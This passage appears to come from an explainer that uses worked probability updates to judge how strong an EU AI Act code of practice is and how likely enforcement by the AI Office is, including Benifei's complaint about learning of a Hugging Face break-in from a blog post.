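The estimate changes once the code appears. Suppose the 30% chance of a late or empty code was 20% for late and 10% for empty. If the code comes out on time, the late outcome is ruled out, and the other probabilities are divided by 0.8 so that they again add up to 100%. Before anyone has read the code, the expected strength is (0.24 + 0.20 + 0.01) ÷ 0.8 = 0.56. If the code turns out to be middling, the estimate falls to 0.50.

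Campaigners who had hoped for a strong code would be disappointed, although 0.50 is slightly better than the 0.47 they should have expected at the vote. The right figure for deciding whether to press for amendments is now 0.50. The original bargain should still be judged by the 0.47, because nobody could have known then which code would arrive.

News about enforcement, such as the AI Office's first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes, needs similar treatment. Suppose someone had put the chance of real enforcement at 60%. A regulator that will eventually enforce the law would almost certainly send such letters, say with a probability of 95%, but one that will never go further might also send them, say with a probability of 60%. The estimate should then rise to

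(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.70

A first fine would raise it far more, because a regulator that never enforces the law doesn't issue fines.

Other news suggests that enforcement is less likely. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. If regulators depend on companies to tell them about incidents, the chance of enforcement should fall. But a regulator that never hears of an incident can't enforce a 72-hour deadline either, so this news is a reason to value both duties less and is little help in judging whether lawmakers should have deferred the detail.
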